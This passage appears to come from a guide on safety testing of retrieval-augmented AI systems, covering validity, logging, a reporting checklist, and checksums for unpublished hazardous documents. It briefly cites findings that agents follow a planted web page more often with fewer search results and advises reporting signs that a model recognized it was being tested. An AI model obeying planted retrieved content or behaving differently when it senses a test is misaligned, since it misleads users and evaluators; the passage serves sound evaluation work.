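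NAAIMES notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In a RAG test, internal validity means that the documents caused the difference a tester attributes to them, so the test needs controls. External validity means that the result also holds in real use, so the collection and questions need to resemble those of the product. Reproducibility requires keeping the documents.

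NAAIMES recommends keeping full logs of inputs and outputs, including those of the judge, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. Testers should also say whether safeguards were on and report any signs that the model recognized the test. For a RAG system, a report should add the following:

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Source and date of the documents | To know which events, sites and recent attacks the collection could not include |
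| Filters used on the collection and during search | To judge whether hazardous documents were missing from the start |
| Number of documents, and how software split them | To compare exposure rates between collections |
| Retriever, number of results and maximum length | To repeat the search and see how much text reached the model |
| Exposure rate, and how people or models labeled the documents | To separate a safe model from a safe set of search results |
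| Share of refusals for lack of information | To avoid mistaking missing documents for caution |
| Which search results came from storage, and their dates | To know whether every model had the same evidence |
| Who can get the hazardous documents, and how | To find out whether anyone else can check the result |

The effect of the number of search results depends on the type of failure. Dong and colleagues found that agents failed more often when they received fewer results, since the planted page then had less competition. An and colleagues found that models given harmful questions tended to be less safe when they received more documents. A developer who changes this setting to fix one problem could therefore make the other worse, and should test for both before release.

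If the hazardous documents are too dangerous to publish, the tester can still publish how many there are on each subject and a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) for each file. Anyone who later gets permission to use the documents can then confirm that they have the same ones.
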